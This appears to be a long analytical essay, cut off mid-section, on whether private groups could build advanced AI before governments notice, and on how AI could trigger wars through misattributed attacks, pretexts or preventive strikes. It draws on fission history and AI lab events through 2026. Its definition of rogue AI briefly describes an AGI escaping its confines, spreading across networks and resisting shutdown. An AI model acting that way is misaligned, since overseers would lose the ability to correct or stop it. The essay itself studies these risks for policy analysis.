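# Whether a Small Private Group Could Build Advanced AI Unnoticed, and How AI Could Start a War Between States

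## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises two questions. First, could a small private group build a very powerful AI system before any government grasped the risk? Second, how might an AI system that foreigners associate with one country start a war between states, especially when an AI attack fails or goes astray and another state gets the blame?

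The two questions are linked because, if private teams build advanced AI and officials notice late, a government may first face its dangers in an emergency involving another country, when the relevant experts work for private firms. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players acted as the US president's security advisers during an AI emergency. The researchers think the United States will probably make policy on very capable AI mainly in response to particular incidents rather than in advance, because the effects could be huge and nobody can say what form they will take. This expectation was their reason for running the exercises, so the exercises cannot confirm it. But many of the players also pointed out that AI talent sits mostly in private firms, and that a government trying to understand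 a hostile system might need those firms' help.

Answering one question still may not settle the other. A government might monitor every laboratory closely and still blame the wrong country for an attack, and a secret project might succeed without ever accessing a foreign network.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Experts disagree about the definition. Smith and colleagues note that some require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others care more about how fast a system could surpass human level. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no common definition, but its editors found that most contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range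 and with some autonomy. If officials cannot agree on whether AGI exists, they will also disagree about whether they are late in responding to it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. In an essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon writes that the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition". He would rather ask what such a system could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

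A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. One example is OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A state programme is an AI or weapons project that a government directs and pays for. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

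Recognition lag is the time between experts seeing that a technology is dangerous and a government acting on it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence or experience of it, which would lengthen the lag. They add that the same complacency may make war less likely, since leaders who do not believe in a rival's superintelligence have no reason to bomb it.

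Nationally shaped AI is AI whose training, rules or use reflect one state's values and interests, or which others see as that state's tool. Because perception is enough, a private company's model can qualify even if no official has ever given the company an order. Rendall and colleagues think leaders will also demand AI of the first kind, built to serve their own interests over humanity's.

Rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions no person ordered. Even a modest system qualifies if it breaks into the wrong computer while pursuing an ordinary task. The Washington Times (2025) reported RAND testimony about an extreme version, an AGI that escapes its confines, operates across computer networks beyond human control and perhaps resists attempts to turn it off.

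Attribution means working out, and stating, who is responsible for an attack. AI makes this harder. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) probing an online service. The service's owner has a record of the requests but no direct way to connect them to whoever runs the agent, so a rogue agent and an obedient one can look identical to the owner.

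*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Suppose a criminal in one country rents out a model that a firm in a second country trained, and a general in a third country picks the target. Each question then has an answer in a different country, and proving one answer does not establish the others. The question of command is often the hardest to settle. The paper leaves it unresolved for a cyber operation that a US government advisory had traced to a Chinese actor, because no public record documents the chain of command between China's security ministry and its army. The paper also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to international law on cyber operations. Under the manual, the mere fact that an operation came from a government's computers is "usually insufficient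 evidence" against that government, but leaders under attack may respond before they have stronger evidence.

### Why states fight when a bargain exists

Any claim that AI could cause a war needs an account of what causes wars in general. The most useful one here is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon points out that war destroys things both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produces. Saying that leaders expected to gain from a war therefore explains little unless we can also say why they could not find an even better deal.

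Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. A will accept any peaceful share above 0.4. B will too, so it will let A have anything below 0.6. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting. In Fearon's notation, where p is A's chance of victory and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range of acceptable bargains runs from p − cA to p + cB. As long as war costs something, that range contains some bargains.

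The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon accepted that some prizes are hard to divide, the standard example being a throne, but doubted that this explains much. Powell (2006) later argued that the real problem in such cases is that the parties cannot trust each other's promises.

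The range of settlements both sides would accept depends on how large the expected damage from war is relative to what is at stake. If the province became twice as valuable while the expected damage stayed the same, each side's damage would fall to 0.05 of the province's value and the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55. Leaders who believe that advanced AI offers lasting dominance over everyone else will consider the damage from almost any war small by comparison, and will have less room to settle.

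Two things can stop states from reaching a bargain even when one exists. The first is hidden information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than foreigners do, and they have reason to bluff. Suppose A and B each think they have a 0.7 chance of winning. Each then demands at least 0.6, and no split gives both of them that much. In the example, agreement becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2. Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had the more accurate picture because they had better intelligence and knew about their own army's reforms, but they could not use it to get a better offer. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned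 to win would have helped Russia stop it. A signal that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising troops, can persuade an opponent, but such signals themselves create a risk of war.

Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but they can measure AI capability only with imprecise tests. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. This only partly fits Fearon's account. By his strict definition, fully rational leaders who disagree about the odds must have different information. If both sides have the same facts about a technology but interpret them differently, he attributes the disagreement to the limits of human reasoning. He suspected that these limits might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do.

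The other obstacle is that neither side can trust the other's promises. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's assurances. If the side that attacks first has a 0.65 chance of winning in the example above, each side must get at least 0.55 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and again no split can satisfy both. Fearon thought that advantages this large were rare, and that a smaller first-strike advantage does harm mostly by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to overcome. He considered preventive war more common. In a preventive war, leaders of a declining state attack because they cannot trust a rising rival to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones.

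Fearon deliberately left out two other explanations: leaders who reason badly, and leaders who start wars because they won't be the ones who die. He called the second explanation "very important empirically". Any account of AI and war should include both.

### Four routes from AI to war

In a misattributed attack, the attack is real but the wrong state is blamed. For example, a rogue AI or a criminal gang might cut off a country's electricity, and the country's leaders might blame the state whose citizens built the model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that somebody might use AI-made disinformation to hide who carried out an attack. In Fearon's terms, this is a problem of hidden information, because the accused government knows that it gave no order, but a guilty government would deny it too. The accused government could invite foreign inspectors into its laboratories,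 which would be a large enough sacrifice to make its denial believable. But it would also be handing over its secrets, much as the Japanese would have done in 1904.

With a deliberate pretext, the leaders already want the war, and the truth of the accusation hardly matters to them. They use the incident to win over their own public, parliament or allies, which reduces their personal political risk in going to war. The difference between a pretext and an honest mistake is whether the same leaders would have fought without the incident. That can be difficult to judge even in a hypothetical case. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company makes an unauthorised attack on drone facilities in a foreign country, and its own government sends in the police. The executives respond with a covert cyberattack on that government,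 partly to make it more willing to attack the foreign country. The government traces the cyberattack and turns its army on the company. If the deception had worked and the government had attacked the foreign country, its leaders would have made an honest mistake, even though the company had deceived them deliberately.

AI can also mislead a government when no attack has taken place, for example through a forged video or a mistaken warning from a system that analyses intelligence. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) worry that AI-made disinformation and shorter decision times could draw great powers into smaller wars. They treat the risk as the product of four terms: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. A 20% rise in each term would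 roughly double the risk. This figure is only an illustration, because Kempkey and colleagues judge which way each term is likely to move but do not claim to know how far.

In a preventive strike, leaders attack a rival's data centres because they expect its AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The AI itself need not attack or deceive anybody. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that a lead of several months might be enough to provoke such strikes. Fearon, in his 2025 essay, thinks AI is unlikely to produce weapons that would justify them. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a war could start even if Fearon is right. A government that already fears a rival's lead will presumably also be quicker to blame that rival for an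 unexplained attack, so these two routes to war could combine.

The evidence on both questions comes from nine cases, ranging from the discovery of nuclear fission to incidents in 2026 and simulated crises. They include disputes that ended without war, because wars alone could not show why some incidents lead to war and others do not. Historical cases can show that a mechanism has affected real leaders, and under what conditions, but nine hand-picked cases cannot show how likely AI is to trigger it again. Fearon conceded that secrecy and mistrust are always present between states, so their presence alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Erik Gartzke went further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin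 came up heads.

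## Nuclear fission, 1938–1942: scientists saw the weapon before governments did

The atomic bomb is a well-documented case of a few scientists understanding a weapon before any government did. In December 1938 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium seemed to turn into much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons. Their colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which they called fission. A splitting nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the process can sustain itself in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

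No government directed the early research on fission. The American Institute of Physics, in *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, describes it as a set of poorly funded university and institute programmes, each setting its own direction.

### An attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had no job or home in 1939, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and tried to get British physicists to join a pact of silence. Szilard predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

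When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's circle then proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships share their results privately, while journals held the papers unpublished as a record of who had made each discovery first. Leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle.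 He also could not count on every rival to keep an unprecedented pact, which is the problem of trust that Fearon describes between states, and whoever broke it would get the credit and perhaps the research money. Besides, an American news service had already published a story about explosive chain reactions in February.

On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Weart recounts that the British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and that German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The facts were available to governments in scientific journals and even in the popular press, but governments lacked people who could tell them how seriously to take those facts.

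### From the Einstein letter to the decision to build

Fermi had already approached the US Navy in March 1939 without reaching an agreement. Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, who on 2 August signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, did not deliver it until 11 October, ten weeks later, after Germany had invaded Poland. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt (1939) replied to Einstein on 19 October, eight days after the delivery, that he had convened a board to investigate.

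The Advisory Committee on Uranium agreed to provide $6,000 for the experiments, although Szilard had estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000. The $6,000 did not arrive until early 1940. When Szilard asked the committee that April to organise secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Until then, physicists who considered a bomb had imagined one containing tons of natural uranium. Frisch, now a refugee in Birmingham, and another émigré, Rudolf Peierls, asked what would happen with pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they concluded that about a pound would be enough for an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. The memorandum reached a senior British defence scientist in March 1940, and by April the government had a committee, later codenamed MAUD, working on the question. As refugees,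 Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee. They served as consultants instead, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

In July 1941 the MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, put his copy in a safe and showed it to nobody, according to a history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant. But a draft had reached Vannevar Bush, the head of Roosevelt's wartime science office. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes what happened next. On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. In November a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned the findings with his approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after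 Pearl Harbor.

### How long each government took

Recognition lag depends on the starting date chosen. The table counts from 22 April 1939, when the French paper persuaded many physicists in several countries at once.

| Country | First official programme or committee | Months | Decision to pursue a bomb | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Army takes over research, September 1939 | 4 | None | – |
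| United States | Advisory Committee on Uranium, October 1939 | 6 | Roosevelt authorises planning, October 1941 | 30 |
| Britain | Committee later called MAUD, April 1940 | 12 | Churchill approves a bomb project, late summer 1941 | 28 |
| Soviet Union | Uranium Commission, July 1940 | 15 | Stalin orders a feasibility study, September 1942 | 41 |

Roosevelt had approved planning but not production, while Stalin had asked only for a report on whether a bomb was possible. Stalin did not order a crash programme until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and 76 months after the French paper.

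These figures also make officials look slower than they were, because for the first year many of the best physicists shared their doubts. Niels Bohr, Fermi and Joliot thought a bomb unlikely or far off, and Weart judges the French group "entirely correct" about bombs as people then conceived them. The British lag falls to about 17 months if measured from March 1940, when Frisch and Peierls had a specific argument for a small bomb. Roosevelt acted three months after the draft MAUD report reached Bush. Governments acted much faster on a warning that gave a mechanism and a quantity than on a general alarm.

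In the Soviet Union, experts slowed the government down. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov wrote to the People's Commissar of Defence to urge military work on uranium. That April, the Radium Institute (1941) assessed proposals by Maslov and his colleagues and called the practical use of fission energy "a more or less distant prospect". Better evidence reached Moscow in October 1941, when a spy supplied a copy of the MAUD report, but nobody acted on it, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, apparently suspected a trap because the material was too good.

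Germany had the shortest lag of the four countries, yet it never tried to build a bomb. Officials took an early interest and set up a research programme, but the country's leaders still had to decide whether the weapon was worth the cost.

### What Flyorov learned from silence

American physicists did eventually keep their fission research secret. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and within weeks he and his colleagues controlled everything American scientists published on the subject, with no officials involved. Fermi had already agreed to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably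 have changed the course of the war.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for news of fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The library probably overstates the letter's effect in crediting it with starting the Soviet programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* states that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Holloway traces the September 1942 order to intelligence about German work and a directive drafted by another physicist.

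Flyorov's inference was still a good one, especially about the United States. German and British physicists had stopped publishing anything of military interest when war broke out, so their silence might have meant very little. American physicists, whose country was still neutral, had published freely until the middle of 1940 and then stopped, which was stronger evidence. But the silence showed only that someone was keeping secrets, so Flyorov could not have known from it that the American effort was about to become enormous while the German one stayed small.

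### Why the physicists could not finish the job

Szilard's group could discover that a bomb might work, but it could not make the material for one. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. Engineers had to use the fact that uranium-238 is slightly heavier, for example by repeatedly forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through a little faster.

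The MAUD committee estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, 25 times what Frisch and Peierls had estimated. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so even a perfect process would need more than 1.6 tonnes of natural uranium to yield that much. In December 1940 Franz Simon, an émigré physicist at Oxford, told the committee that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost £5 million. The alternative was to make plutonium, an artificial element that also fissions easily. That required large reactors and then chemical plants to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

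By the usual estimates, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, more than 300,000 times the first grant to Szilard and Fermi, and employed some 130,000 workers at its peak. The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where one building was half a mile long, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Even Britain, which had produced the first convincing case for a bomb, could not afford to build one alone during the war.

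Spies gave the Soviet programme much of the knowledge for a bomb, but it still needed uranium, workers and time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get its uranium, and by 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, many of them miners. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) credits intelligence with saving about a year.

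### A race against a project that had stalled

Most of the scientists who pressed for an Allied bomb did so because they feared a German one. Einstein's letter pointed to German interest in Czech uranium. It ended by noting that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium research (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). This showed German interest in uranium but was weak evidence of a weapon.

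Frisch and Peierls wrote that they had no information about German work and that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of the idea. They still recommended starting production. They reasoned that no shelter could protect against such a bomb, so the best defence would be the threat of using another in return. Separating the uranium would take at least months, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would be too late. The argument is hard to fault if a German bomb was even moderately likely. But it would have justified the same race even if Germany had been doing nothing, and finding no German project could have ended the race only if the search had been thorough.

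The German army's ordnance office took over the country's fission research in September 1939. The physicist Werner Heisenberg described the task as examining "the possibilities of the technical exploitation of atomic energy", as quoted in Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Historians still dispute whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, lacked enthusiasm or held back deliberately.

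An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies to find out how close the Germans had come to building a bomb. The Germans had no bomb and no working reactor. The Allies had been racing to build a bomb before Germany did, but Germany had largely given up the effort three years earlier. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article in the CIA's internal journal, Henry Lowenhaupt judged that the Germans had been close to a self-sustaining reaction but had suffered from poor coordination and "paltry official backing". Holloway cites an estimate that the entire German project employed about 1,000 people.

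### How well the comparison with AI holds

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known use of this history in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to ignore the technology, as they had ignored Szilard, until evidence from new models created a consensus, and then to move very quickly. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. He thought start-ups could neither keep out Chinese spies nor provide an acceptable chain of command for such a weapon.

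His account of the 1940s makes the United States look slower than it was. He says the British government reached its conclusion in March 1941 and the Americans launched a full effort only in December. But the final MAUD report dates from July, and Roosevelt authorised planning in October. The larger pattern he describes, of slow attention followed by sudden commitment, fits the record.

The comparison with AI is fairly close in terms of who held the knowledge. In 1939 a small number of physicists understood chain reactions, and today a small number of researchers, most of them in private firms, understand how to train the strongest models. Physicists published by default, however, so Flyorov could notice when they stopped. AI laboratories already keep their best methods from competitors, as Aschenbrenner points out, so an observer today would find it hard to tell a secret weapons programme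 from ordinary commercial caution.

The comparison with AI largely fails on funding, because Szilard needed the state to buy his graphite, while today's frontier laboratories raise their own money. Aschenbrenner expected training clusters costing over $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, several times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's dollars. The state gained control of fission research gradually, by paying for it. The US Navy put in $100,000 in July 1940, and Bush's organisation added $40,000 that November. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee, according to the Department of Energy's history of early uranium research. In March 1942, about 29 months after the first committee met, army engineers began attending the programme's meetings, and scientists soon had only what OSTI, the department's information office, calls "a supporting role". A government that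 wanted the same control over a rich AI company would have to use law, contracts or force.

An observer could also learn more from a uranium enrichment plant than from a large data centre. Both are hard to hide, but an enrichment plant has very few uses, whereas the same data centre can run an online shop or train a dangerous model. Frisch and Peierls were badly wrong to believe that an enrichment plant need not be large enough to attract attention. Yet the Manhattan Project's size did not make it public, although Soviet intelligence did find out about it. Most of Congress knew nothing about the project, and neither did Harry Truman as vice president, even though his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had sat on the group that set policy.

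Theft may be the most important difference between the bomb and AI. After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had four years of mining and construction to do. A thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for government-grade security, but it weakens his comparison, because controlling the data center where a model was trained would not ensure control of the model.

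Critics object more broadly that his premises would also have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity was enormously powerful, it spread fast, and no modern army can do without it. Steel, computing and the internet also fit the description. In each case private firms did most of the work and the state became a customer. Governments usually protect military secrets at the last stages of production, so an air force can guard a bomber's blueprints without running the power stations that supply the factory. If AGI turns out to be a general input that thousands of firms put to different uses, officials could keep their own applications secret and leave the rest of the industry alone.

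Defenders of the analogy answer that advanced chips and the huge clusters that use them are a bottleneck for AI, comparable to enriched uranium, that a government could control. Electricity had no such bottleneck. Some defenders also worry that by the time a system is impressive enough to alarm officials, the chips and methods needed to copy it might already have spread. A government could then start a Manhattan Project too late to have a monopoly.

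The dispute depends on whether a trained model is closer to a weapon or to a raw material, which the history of fission cannot settle. That history does count against Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. During the war, four governments with access to much the same physics considered an atomic bomb. Only the United States built the plants needed to make one before the war ended, and Germany, whose scientists had discovered fission, decided not to try.

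## Private AI laboratories and when governments took notice, 2010–2026

Officials gained control of fission research by paying for it, but they never gained control of AI research this way. Instead, they had to notice what private companies were doing and then decide whether to interfere.

| Date | What private groups did | People and money | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2014 | DeepMind starts in London; Google buys it | Perhaps 75 staff at the sale; reported price $400–650 million | Nothing specific |
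| 2015–2016 | OpenAI starts; DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a Go champion | OpenAI's backers pledge $1 billion | US report, October 2016; Chinese national AI plan, July 2017 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 | 31 authors; $1 billion from Microsoft the year before | Little specific |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | About 375 staff | Voluntary commitments, Bletchley summit and first safety institutes, all in 2023 |
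| December 2024 – January 2025 | DeepSeek releases V3 and R1 | Under 200 staff; $5.6 million for V3's final training run | US chip restrictions, April 2025; California safety law, September 2025 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | $65 billion raised in one funding round that spring | US executive order and export controls, June; White House Accord, September |
| Summer–December 2026 | Unreleased models find weaknesses in encryption | Not public | Private talks from the summer; public warning, 2 December |

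### From DeepMind to ChatGPT

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, openly aiming to build AGI. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company, the founders asked it for an ethics board and a ban on military use because no state offered such safeguards.

AI first caught officials' attention in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, before a huge Asian television audience. Sixteen months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In an October 2016 report, the White House considered superintelligence and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. Neither government treated AI as an urgent danger.

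In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, because it feared misuse. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating the risk, and OpenAI released the full model that November. It introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Outsiders estimated that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost roughly $5–12 million, which a medium-sized company could afford.

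ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, ran on an improved relative of GPT-3 that paying developers could already use. The main change for officials was that anyone could now try it. The White House summoned the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, and in July seven companies promised to test their models before release and share information about risks. In October President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. The next month, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes to test models.

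The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting rule, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

### DeepSeek, a small team in an unexpected place

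Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Many of its staff were recent graduates of Chinese universities, and it had no known backing from the state or a large technology company. Its R1 model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run it.

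DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. That is about 57 days of continuous use. Nvidia had slowed the H800 down to satisfy US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

The company acknowledged that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the machines. At around $30,000 each, 2,048 such chips would cost some $60 million. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before American export controls began in October 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated total spending on servers at $1.6 billion. That is an outsider's guess, but even a much lower figure would mean that DeepSeek had a lot of equipment despite its small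 staff. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, which would mean that OpenAI had paid for part of the work.

DeepSeek startled American officials and investors. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. But the report containing the $5.6 million figure had been online for a month, and DeepSeek's low prices had set off a price war in China in May 2024. American officials had restricted chip sales because they expected China to build strong models, but they were surprised by which company did it, how soon and how cheaply.

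The Chinese government seems to have noticed slightly earlier. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting with experts and business leaders on 20 January, a week before the market panic. But the government had put its hopes mainly in larger companies, and there is little sign that it had planned DeepSeek's success. That spring, the press reported new limits on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff, which suggests that officials began treating the company as a national asset after it succeeded.

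Neither government saw DeepSeek's importance until its work was public. But DeepSeek published its methods and used an approach OpenAI had already shown to work, so the case is weak evidence about whether a team that wanted to hide could have done the same.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the model found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software, and automated tests had run that line five million times without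 detecting the flaw. Anthropic offered the model to a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software before criminals acquired similar tools.

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking abilities, which it had not set out to build, to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. An official looking for a cyberweapons project would have seen only the company's work on improving a coding assistant.

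Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's internal systems, according to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. The public announcement came six weeks later. An Anthropic official told Nextgov, in *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), that the company had briefed senior people across the government before any outsider received the model. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the leading AI companies about security about a week before the announcement. Vance had championed deregulation, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that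 a White House briefing on Mythos had worried him. Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs to warn them about the model in the week of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026).

Some experts suspected a marketing ploy. A company's warning about its own product is hard to judge because it also advertises the product's power. But holding back a product that customers want costs money, so it is closer to the kind of signal that Fearon thought a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, asked whether the warning was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine" but told people to take it seriously.

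Turning concern into policy took longer. By early May the administration was considering Pentagon safety tests for AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House then invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order, but abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump explained on 21 May that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

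He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. The order also called for a voluntary clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

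### The export controls of June 2026

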